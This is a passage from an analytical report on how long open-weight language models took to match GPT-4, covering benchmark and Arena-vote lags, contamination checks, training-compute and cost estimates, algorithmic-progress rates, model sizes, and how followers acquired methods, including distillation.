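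That pairing is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's index, on which DeepSeek-V3 scores more than five points above Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B had already passed Opus in July. The lag behind Opus was therefore under five months or almost ten, depending on the index. On a third index, by Cloutier and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o, seven months after GPT-4o's release, whereas Epoch AI's scores give a lag of a little over two months. A precise-looking average lag can therefore hide disagreements of about five months over individual models.

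A single test avoids the problem of how to combine results, and Epoch AI ran one, GPQA Diamond, on many models itself, with the same instructions for each. This is the hardest part of GPQA, and guessing earns about 25%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 33%. The main open-weight models did as follows:

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 25% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 29% |
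| Mixtral 8x22B | 17 April 2024 | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 July 2024 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 51% |

Mixtral 8x22B matched GPT-4 thirteen months after GPT-4's original release. This comparison uses the weaker June version of GPT-4, but using the 35.7% that Anthropic quoted for GPT-4 would make the match only one day later, with the release of Llama 3 70B. Each score has a standard error of roughly two to four points, so even Mixtral 8x7B's 29% could be a tie with GPT-4, which would cut the lag to nine months. DeepSeek-V2 was the first open-weight model to beat GPT-4 by more than chance would easily explain.

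GPQA is an imperfect measure of the lag because it came out in November 2023, after GPT-4's release. Developers of later models could have trained them on its questions, which was not possible for GPT-4. They could also have chosen training data that suited this kind of question without using the questions themselves.

By the end of 2024, open-weight models had comfortably passed GPT-4 but had not caught up with the new reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, then the best downloadable model in Epoch AI's tests, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 points on the hardest level of MATH. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025.

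### Users' votes

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, show a match with GPT-4 earlier than most benchmarks do. Cohere released Command R+ on 4 April 2024, with weights that anyone could download for non-commercial use. A few days later LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced that Command R+ had matched the March 2023 version of GPT-4 after more than 13,000 votes. That was less than thirteen months after GPT-4's release. Llama 3 70B followed on 18 April and soon had a clearer lead over the same version of GPT-4.

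The ratings work much like those in chess. A model rated d points higher than another should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, ignoring ties. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%. With thousands of votes, a small lead can be statistically significant but hard for any one user to notice.

Users' votes measure preference, which isn't the same as capability. In May 2024 LMSYS examined why Llama 3 70B was doing well. It did best on open-ended writing and creative requests, and worse on mathematics and programming. Its win rate against the leading closed models fell as the prompts got harder. It also had a friendlier, more conversational tone, which appeared more often in the contests it won. A few months later LMSYS found that longer answers with more formatting attracted extra votes. When it corrected for this, Claude 3.5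 Sonnet rose in the ranking and some small models, such as GPT-4o mini, fell.

Newer models also had more recent knowledge. The original GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, so voters in 2024 could ask about events that the data did not cover. This advantage and voters' preference for style may explain why Llama 3 70B beat GPT-4 in the votes while scoring more than three points below it on Epoch AI's index. April 2024 is therefore a good date for when people first liked an open-weight model's answers as much as GPT-4's, but open-weight models probably matched GPT-4's ability on difficult work a little later.

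Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model in Arena ratings fell from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The best American model's Arena lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in the same period. The final figures are identical because DeepSeek-R1 was both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese one.

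Percentages are an awkward way to report gaps between these ratings because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink every percentage gap without changing the predicted results. At the ratings of the time, a gap of 8% was roughly 90 points, enough for the closed model to win about 63% of contests, and a gap of 1.7% was a little over 20 points, enough to win about 53%. The gap narrowed a great deal, but users had often preferred the weaker model's answers even at the start.

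The AI Index also compared American and Chinese models on benchmarks. The American lead at the end of each year, in percentage points, was:

| Benchmark | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Some of this convergence reflects the limits of the tests. Once the leading models answer almost all the answerable questions on MMLU, a follower can close the gap in scores without matching the leaders' other abilities. MMMU was harder for the models of 2024, and the American lead on it shrank by less than half. All these figures are differences in score, not lags in months, and they compare followers with the frontier at the time, which by 2024 was well above the original GPT-4.

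### Whether equal scores meant equal ability

A follower might match GPT-4 on a public benchmark only because its training data contained the test problems, which is known as contamination. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, the public set of school arithmetic problems. A model that had memorised the public problems instead of learning arithmetic should do worse on the new ones.

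Several families of models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, including Mistral AI's models and Microsoft's small Phi models. The largest drop was 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in the final one. The leading closed models, including GPT-4, showed little sign of the problem. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more on GSM1k, as one would expect if memorisation was partly to blame. But even the models with large drops solved many of the new problems, so they had also learned some arithmetic.

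The result matters most where a follower only just reached GPT-4's level. Qwen2-72B and DeepSeek-V2 are within half a point of GPT-4 in Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, so correcting for even a small amount of contamination would put either one behind. Phi-4's score is also somewhat suspect, because the model has only 14 billion parameters and comes from one of the families that did poorly on GSM1k, yet it scores higher on Epoch AI's index than Llama 3.1 405B. Leaving Phi-4 out of the table above would make little difference, since DeepSeek-V3 reached a score of 130 two weeks later.

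A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared nine whose questions are public with eight whose questions are at least partly private. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests.

The method resembles the score-by-score table above. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open-weight model doing so. The lags are backward-looking, meaning that each is dated to the open-weight model's release. If the same two models crossed several thresholds on one benchmark, the analysts counted only one of those thresholds. They also discarded a threshold if an important model was missing from the results and would probably have changed the answer. This left about 110 lags.

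On both public and private tests, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets of tests have no benchmark in common, so their agreement makes the trend more believable. When the analysts counted only Chinese open-weight models instead of all open-weight models, the lag was noticeably longer before July 2024 and almost the same afterwards. This suggests that until Llama 3.1, how quickly open-weight models followed the frontier depended largely on Meta and other developers outside China.

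The private tests might exaggerate the lag for several reasons. To keep their questions secret, some testers avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. These companies sometimes introduce subtle faults in how they run a model, which lower its score. Some of the private tests are also not completely private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the developers of closed models may have seen questions from the ARC-AGI puzzles when their models took the test. Benchmarks also usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

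The analysts nevertheless suspect that the gap is even larger in everyday work than on private tests. Large closed developers have more paying customers and more feedback from real use, and may care less about benchmark scores. The analysts acknowledge that this is speculation, but a newer test points in a similar direction. In September 2026 Epoch AI tested how well models could reason about furniture assembly from 60 photographs of three builds. Open-weight models were about seven months behind, compared with four months on the broader index earlier in the year.

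The 2026 difference between public and private tests does not apply directly to GPT-4. Doubling the 16-month lag would put the first open-weight match in late 2025, but by then even fairly small open-weight models were far above GPT-4 on every measure described here. The analysis is also weakest for 2023 and 2024, because many of the early results, including most MMLU and GSM8K scores, come from developers' own reports, and developers gave their models different numbers of example questions.

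Llama 3.1 405B leads GPT-4 by enough to allow for a fair amount of doubt about its scores. In the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's scores, the low end of its range is 126.5, still above GPT-4's central estimate of 126.0. On GPQA Diamond it scored 18 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-4, a larger difference than the worst drop in the GSM1k study. Contamination could explain part of this lead but would have to be unusually severe to explain all of it. A reader who still distrusts the result could measure the lag to DeepSeek-V3 instead, whose lead on the index is more than twice as large. The lag would then be 21.5 months.

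### The lag for GPT-4 alone

Each estimate below runs from 14 March 2023 to the day the developer released the model's weights, even where the votes or test results came later.

| Measure | What counts as a match | First open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | About equal in users' votes | Command R+ | 12.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Clearer lead in users' votes | Llama 3 70B | 13.2 |
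| GPQA Diamond, run by Epoch AI | Equal to the June 2023 version | Mixtral 8x22B | 13.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Epoch AI | Clearly above the June 2023 version | DeepSeek-V2 | 13.8 |
| ECI, October 2025 edition | Not significantly below | DeepSeek-V2 | 13.8 |
| ECI, October 2025 edition | Higher score | Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | 16.3 |
| MMLU, developers' own results | Higher score | Llama 3.1 405B | 16.3 |
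| Epoch AI's 2024 report | Matches the first version of GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | About 16 |

These estimates support a lag of 13 to 16 months for open weights. They are not independent, because the ECI draws on many of the same benchmarks and three of the rows depend on the same Meta release. The lower end is right for someone who wants answers that users like about as much as GPT-4's, or who accepts a statistical tie. For someone who needs a model at least as good as GPT-4 on a broad range of tasks, 16 months is the better figure, and if it is wrong, it is probably too short.

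## How much computing power it took to match GPT-4

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model clearly better than GPT-4, with almost twice as much computation as OpenAI probably used for GPT-4. Models that clearly matched GPT-4 with less computation came two to five months later. GPT-4-level ability therefore spread first because rich companies paid for it, and only later because it had become cheap. The exceptions are two Chinese models from the spring of 2024 that roughly tied with GPT-4 and were already cheap to train.

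### Estimating training compute

For a model of known size, the estimate of training compute is again 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about six operations, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training program calculates how to correct the error.

Some models are "mixtures of experts", which means that they consist of many parts and only a few of these process any given token. For such a model, N counts only the active parameters, those that work on each token, a convention that *UberWeb* (2026) also follows in its compute estimates. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so its training compute was:

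6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 16% of the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

The hardware figures fit this result. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main stage of training, which implies about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. That is roughly a third of the top speed of its Nvidia H800 chips at ordinary 16-bit precision, a normal rate for a large run. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the chips are about twice as fast, so it used a smaller share of their top speed by that measure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours from the model's design. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own description of the model, so they show that its figures are consistent but can't prove that they are true.

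Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis of training efficiency. The model's total in the table comes from applying the same rule to that figure. Microsoft's Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, so even with as many training tokens as Qwen2.5-72B, it would have needed only 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7% of GPT-4's total. However, it is doubtful that Phi-4 matched GPT-4. Meta stated the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the other figures come from Epoch AI.

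| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's compute | Result against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 100% | |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 5% | Statistical tie at best |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 14% | Near tie |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 181% | Clear match |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 37% | Match |
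| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 16% | Clear match |

The answer depends heavily on whether DeepSeek-V2 or Qwen2-72B counts as a match for GPT-4. If either does, open-weight developers reached that level before Meta did, and with much less computation. But DeepSeek-V2 falls more than a point and a half short of GPT-4 in the later edition of Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores of 84.2% on MMLU and 64.6% on HumanEval for the base version of Qwen2-72B, a little over two points below GPT-4 on each. So by mid-2024 a developer could get close to GPT-4 with a seventh of the computation or less, but the first one to pass it comfortably had used more computation than OpenAI.

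Meta deliberately kept the standard Transformer design with few changes and attributed its gains mainly to better data and larger scale. Other early rivals also seem to have trained at about GPT-4's scale. Epoch AI estimates 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 3.0 × 10^25 for Grok-2, 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2, and 1.6 × 10^25 each for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Those last two figures are weak evidence because Epoch AI inferred them from the models' benchmark scores. With this method, a model that scores like GPT-4 will get a compute estimate similar to GPT-4's. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The figure for Grok-2 is more reliable because it is based on xAI's hardware and training time. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 took only 40%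 of GPT-4's compute, but its claim to have matched GPT-4 has less support than any other company's.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's cost estimate became famous as the price of a model that could compete with the best American ones. It is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
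| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million figure is a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat the final run for someone who already knew exactly what to do. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure leaves out earlier research and the trial runs in which DeepSeek tested designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and data costs. During fine-tuning, DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability from one of its R1 models to V3, and the 5,000 chip-hours for that stage can hardly include the development of R1. A newcomer with $5.6 million would also have needed someone willing to rent it a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips for two months.

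GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about 18 times as much. Training compute accounts for a factor of 6.4, which leaves a factor of 2.8 for cheaper computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, which would give a factor of 1.9 over the 21 months between the two releases. Nobody has published a breakdown of GPT-4's cost, so the rest could be a real saving or could reflect a difference in what the two cost figures cover.

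Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released six months before DeepSeek-V3, may be a better comparison. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek reported roughly similar results for V3 and Sonnet on a range of benchmarks. V3's training run was several times cheaper than Sonnet's, but this gap is much smaller than the one between V3 and GPT-4, which cost $100 million.

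### How fast the required compute fell

The yearly fall in required compute is the ratio of the two models' compute, raised to the power of one over the number of years between them. DeepSeek-V3 came out 1.79 years after GPT-4:

(2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 3.3 × 10^24)^(1/1.79) ≈ 2.8

The compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, or halved about every eight months. This figure is rough because it is based on only two models. The rate would be 1.9 if OpenAI used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, and 4.2 if it used twice as much. Counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, gives a rate of 2.2.

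The estimate depends even more on which later model is compared with GPT-4. The same calculation shows compute falling by a factor of 1.9 a year for Qwen2.5-72B, 4.8 for Qwen2-72B and 14 for DeepSeek-V2, but rising for Llama 3.1 405B. If Llama 3.1 405B replaces GPT-4 as the starting point, the estimated fall becomes absurdly fast. DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same on MMLU five months later with less than a tenth of the compute, which extrapolates to a fall by a factor of more than 300 a year. Most of that reflects how lavishly Meta had used compute.

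DeepSeek-V3 was also better than GPT-4, so a model that only equalled GPT-4 would have needed even less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places GPT-4o 0.17 units above GPT-4 on its scale of ability, which by its central estimate is equivalent to 2.75 times as much training compute. DeepSeek-V3 scored at least as high as GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index. Adjusting for this 2.75-fold difference raises the yearly reduction in the compute needed to match GPT-4 from a factor of 2.8 to about 5.

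### Why published estimates range from 3 to 60

The lowest of the well-known estimates comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, showing how well each predicted the next token in three standard collections of text. They fitted a formula in which a model's error depends on its size and amount of training data, and better methods make both more effective each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly three each year.

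This is almost exactly the rate from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3, but the agreement is partly luck. The 2024 study deliberately excludes everything developers do after the main stage of training, such as fine-tuning, which can greatly improve a model's benchmark scores without making it better at predicting ordinary text. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is untrue and may have biased the result in either direction.

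The December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues combines 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one measure of ability, the method behind Epoch AI's index. It models ability, C, as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. Estimating k requires families of models that differ only in size, and the researchers had only three, all from Meta. With the average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

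The result depends heavily on which model family k comes from. The first Llama models give a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The researchers also left out models they knew were distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. That is reasonable for measuring how much the methods themselves have improved, but a developer trying to match GPT-4 has no reason to avoid distillation. The estimate is therefore probably too low for the spread of GPT-4-level AI.

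The highest estimate is specifically for catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, it tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach that score so far, and fits a line through these records. The median rate of decline across scores is 16-fold a year. An average using weights the author chose by judgement is about 60-fold a year.

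For GPT-4's level, the same analysis gives a much lower rate. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on this index, and the compute needed to reach a score of 20 fell by a factor of 8.6 a year between March 2023 and July 2025. Repeating the calculation with one record-setting model left out each time gives factors from about 8 to 33. When *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses only the models whose compute is known with confidence, the factor rises to 40 a year, but GPT-4 is not among those models, and the trend line starts in July 2024 with a Meta model that took a lot of compute to train.

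The wide spread of MIRI's results also drew criticism. At one score, the fit implied that the training compute needed fell by an implausible factor of 30,000 a year. A critic argued that two models trained with very large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok-3, had inflated the results. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44 and the median stayed the same, and the critic withdrew the claim. Two other objections are harder to answer. Developers may increasingly train for the benchmarks, and newer reasoning models do more of their computation while answering, which training compute doesn't count. The author's overall guess was a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. The critic also thought a factor of 3 was too low for catching up.

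The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The threefold annual fall in the computing power needed reflects only how much more efficiently developers learned to train models to predict text. The higher rates also include gains from better fine-tuning, distillation, data chosen for the skills that benchmarks test, and some extra thinking time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a good case that better data explains much of the total. Its best guess for the overall rate is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

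Some improvements also save more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gain in efficiency at 2023 scales (measured logarithmically) to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the modern Transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and data. The researchers extrapolated these results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. If the results are even roughly right, long-run averages are a poor guide to the period after March 2023, because GPT-4 was already a Transformer and its followers could not make that saving again.

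The computing power needed to match GPT-4 fell in the years after its release, and a factor of three to nine a year seems the most defensible range. The low end comes from comparing only GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and the high end from the record-setting models that MIRI identifies at GPT-4's level.

### Access for followers, performance for leaders

Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of how falling costs spread AI capabilities. An investment of i dollars buys an amount of computation f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware. That computation yields a performance p = f_a(f_h(i)), which depends on the quality of the algorithms. Both functions improve over time, so each year the same performance costs less (the access effect) and the same investment buys better performance (the performance effect).

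Suppose there are three groups: a few large investors, some mid-sized companies and many individuals. The large investors reach a new capability first. As efficiency improves, the mid-sized companies reach it too, and eventually individuals do, but by then the large investors have more advanced capabilities. Followers therefore eventually reach any given level but stay behind the leaders, unless there is a ceiling above which better performance is impossible or useless.

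GPT-4's history fits this broad outline. OpenAI, a large investor, reached GPT-4-level performance first, and DeepSeek later matched it with a sixth of the compute. By then OpenAI had released o1, which scores more than seven points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on Epoch AI's index. The gap on MMLU nearly disappeared, apparently because scores were close to the test's ceiling.

The order of events fits the model less well. Its basic version holds each group's spending constant, so followers can catch up only through greater efficiency, but Meta and xAI caught up by spending more. Pilz and colleagues considered rising investment, but they expected it mainly from the leaders and thought it would widen the gap. For almost two years, OpenAI seems to have done little to increase investment in the models it released. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5, from February 2025, at 6.4 × 10^25,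 only about three times GPT-4's total. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the compute followers had to match was growing slowly. xAI's Grok-3, from the same month, used far more, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 22 times GPT-4's total.

Pilz and colleagues also pointed out that a large investor can spare everyone else the cost of training by publishing a model's weights. This mattered more than the access effect to the spread of GPT-4-level AI. Meta published the weights of a GPT-4-level model on 23 July 2024, and from then on anyone with suitable hardware could use the model for only the cost of running it. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, reached that level on a much smaller training budget, but by then users no longer needed a cheap training run to get the capability.

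### Who trained at this scale

Epoch AI's list of the 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's total, shows how few developers took the expensive route by June 2025:

| Country | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | OpenAI 8, Google 6, Anthropic 5, Meta 2, xAI 2, Inflection 2, Nvidia 1 |
| China | 4 | Zhipu 2, ByteDance 1, Huawei 1 |
| France | 2 | Mistral AI 2 |
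| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Aramco 1 |

The three companies that led in 2023 account for 19 of the 33 models. Three of the 33 generate video, and Meta was still training one of its two models. For many of the closed models, Epoch AI had to guess the computing power used from the model's performance or the developer's resources.

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list, although both published models that clearly outperformed GPT-4. A government that used 10^25 FLOP as its threshold for GPT-4-level ability would have missed these two companies, which were among the most important developers outside the United States. It would also have counted Aramco, the Saudi oil company, whose Metabrain model crossed the threshold but is not among the models known to match GPT-4.

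### How small a GPT-4-level model became

Training compute and model size have both fallen, but these are separate trends. Under the 6 × N × D rule, a developer can halve a model's size and double its data for the same compute. The 2022 Chinchilla study recommended about 20 tokens per parameter to get the best model from a given amount of training compute. Alibaba used 250 for Qwen2.5-72B. Such a high ratio uses training compute less efficiently but produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

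Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and GPT-4o about 200 billion. OpenAI has disclosed neither number. Erdil inferred GPT-4o's size from its price and speed. OpenAI served it at 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo, and charged a third as much. He warned that this estimate could be off by a factor of two. He thought one of the main reasons models had shrunk was the surge in demand after GPT-4's release, which made running costs matter more, and that distillation had probably helped too.

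The sizes of open-weight models are public. By December 2024, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B both scored above the original GPT-4 on Artificial Analysis's index. At two bytes per parameter, a model of GPT-4's reported size would take up 3,600 gigabytes, enough to fill 45 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in half a byte loses some accuracy but reduces Llama 3.3 70B to 35 gigabytes, which can fit on a good laptop.

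DeepSeek-V3 took relatively little compute to train, but it needs a lot of memory to run. Only 37 billion of its parameters are used for each token, but the machine must hold all 671 billion because the next token may need different ones. Even at one byte each, they don't fit in the memory of a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Alibaba's and Meta's models of about 70 billion parameters were therefore much more useful to someone with a single computer, even though each took about twice as much compute to train.

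Phi-4 needs only 28 gigabytes of memory, or about 7 when compressed, so it can run on a graphics card made for video games. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) claim in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that it answers science and mathematics questions substantially better than GPT-4, which had generated training data for earlier Phi models. A model this small may not match GPT-4's breadth of knowledge, however. In Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the 14-billion-parameter model scores 79.7% on MMLU and the 7-billion-parameter model scores 74.2%, both well below GPT-4's 86.4%.

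Small models improved quickly in 2025, partly by generating longer reasoning before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but only 3 billion active, came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index with about a tenth of the training compute. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the cost at roughly $38, compared with $3.40.

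By July 2025, a 1.2-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 4.0, from the South Korean company LG, had passed GPT-4 on the same index. It takes up about 2.4 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone. The index favours recent kinds of task, such as using software tools, that few developers trained for at the time of GPT-4. The critic who had examined MIRI's data could not explain how such a small model scored so well.

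## How followers obtained the methods and data

Most of the knowledge needed to build a model like GPT-4 was public before OpenAI released it, so followers did not need GPT-4's exact methods. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest evidence. It surpassed GPT-4 with a simpler design, in which every parameter works on each token, whereas unconfirmed reports from 2023 describe GPT-4 as a mixture of experts. Many followers still lacked experience, well-prepared data or a reason to spend the money. They got these from research papers, shared software, each other's reports, people who changed jobs and, most controversially, the outputs of models better than their own.

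### A public example and public research

GPT-4 encouraged rivals to pay for larger training runs. Five weeks after GPT-4's release, Google merged its two AI research divisions, Google Brain and DeepMind, and in May 2023 it announced that it was training Gemini. But ChatGPT had already alarmed Google in late 2022, and Anthropic's founders had believed in scaling since their work on GPT-3, so GPT-4 may only have made both companies move faster. Cloutier and colleagues describe a recurring cycle in which one laboratory releases an advance and the others work out how it was done and reproduce it. As far as outsiders can tell, much of GPT-4's advance came from scale, so rivals had less to work out.

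Followers could read about the basic methods in published papers. Google researchers had published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind had published the Chinchilla study on model size and data in 2022. That year OpenAI also described how to turn a program that continues text into an assistant. People write good answers for the model to imitate, then rank the model's own attempts. Developers train a second model to predict those rankings, then train the first to produce answers that the second model predicts people will rank highly.

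Much of the software was free too. Training a model of this size requires software that splits it over many chips and keeps them all busy. Nvidia published its code for this, Megatron-LM, in 2019, and Microsoft published a similar tool, DeepSpeed. Meta and the Israeli company AI21 both used Megatron-LM code in models of about GPT-3's size. Sid Black, an engineer with the volunteer group EleutherAI, found the two tools frustrating to extend but was glad to have them. The tools saved engineering time but didn't ease the shortage of chips.

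Most of the raw text was on the public web, and filtering it was harder than obtaining it. Part of that work was public by April 2024, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released FineWeb, a dataset of about 15 trillion tokens of filtered web text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a similar amount, 15.6 trillion tokens.

### Reports by followers

Meta's report on Llama 3 contains much of what OpenAI had left out of its own. It gives the mix of training text, which was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% languages other than English. Meta also explains how it used Llama 2 to judge the quality of web pages, then trained smaller programs that needed less computing power to judge the rest the same way. Newcomers could also learn which failures to prepare for. During one 54-day stretch of training, 419 unexpected failures interrupted the run,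 about one every three hours, and Meta traced most of them to hardware.

DeepSeek's reports on V2 and V3 are more useful to someone short of chips. The V2 report describes a way to compress the data a model stores about text it has already processed, which cut the memory that data takes up by 93% compared with DeepSeek's previous model. The V3 report describes the company's 8-bit training method. Alibaba disclosed less about Qwen2.5, but said it used its earlier Qwen2 models to filter training text and generate some of it.

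These reports came too late to help the first companies that matched GPT-4. Meta published its report on the same day as the 405B model, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B only eight weeks later, probably too soon to have changed its main training run. The reports helped later models, such as Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2025 and which closely followed DeepSeek-V3's design. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, considers this habit of building on each other's work an advantage of the Chinese laboratories. He writes that technical secrets also spread in Silicon Valley, but through conversations between friends after work.

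### People who changed jobs

Several early challengers had founders from the leading laboratories. Former OpenAI employees, including Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's first author, founded Anthropic in 2021. Mistral AI's three founders were Arthur Mensch, who had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on the first Llama at Meta. Two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, came from DeepMind.

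Anthropic's founders knew what it took to train GPT-3, but they left OpenAI well before it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so they could not have taken the finished recipe with them. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that a valuable technical secret may be as short as one sentence, and that researchers often carry such secrets from one employer to the next. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) also lists thefts. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology, and in January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had taken confidential files, many of them on AI chips. Nobody has publicly linked either theft to a model that matched GPT-4.

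The time saved by founders' experience is hard to estimate because experienced founders also attracted money. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Alibaba, which grew out of online retail, both reached GPT-4's level without founders from OpenAI or DeepMind, though later than Anthropic did.

### How distillation works

In distillation, the model that learns is known as the student, and the model whose outputs it trains on as the teacher. A developer collects a large number of prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. It then discards the bad ones, for example by running the teacher's code or checking a final number against a known solution, and trains the student to produce the rest. If x is a prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the training reduces

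L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. The loss L falls as the student finds the teacher's answers less surprising.

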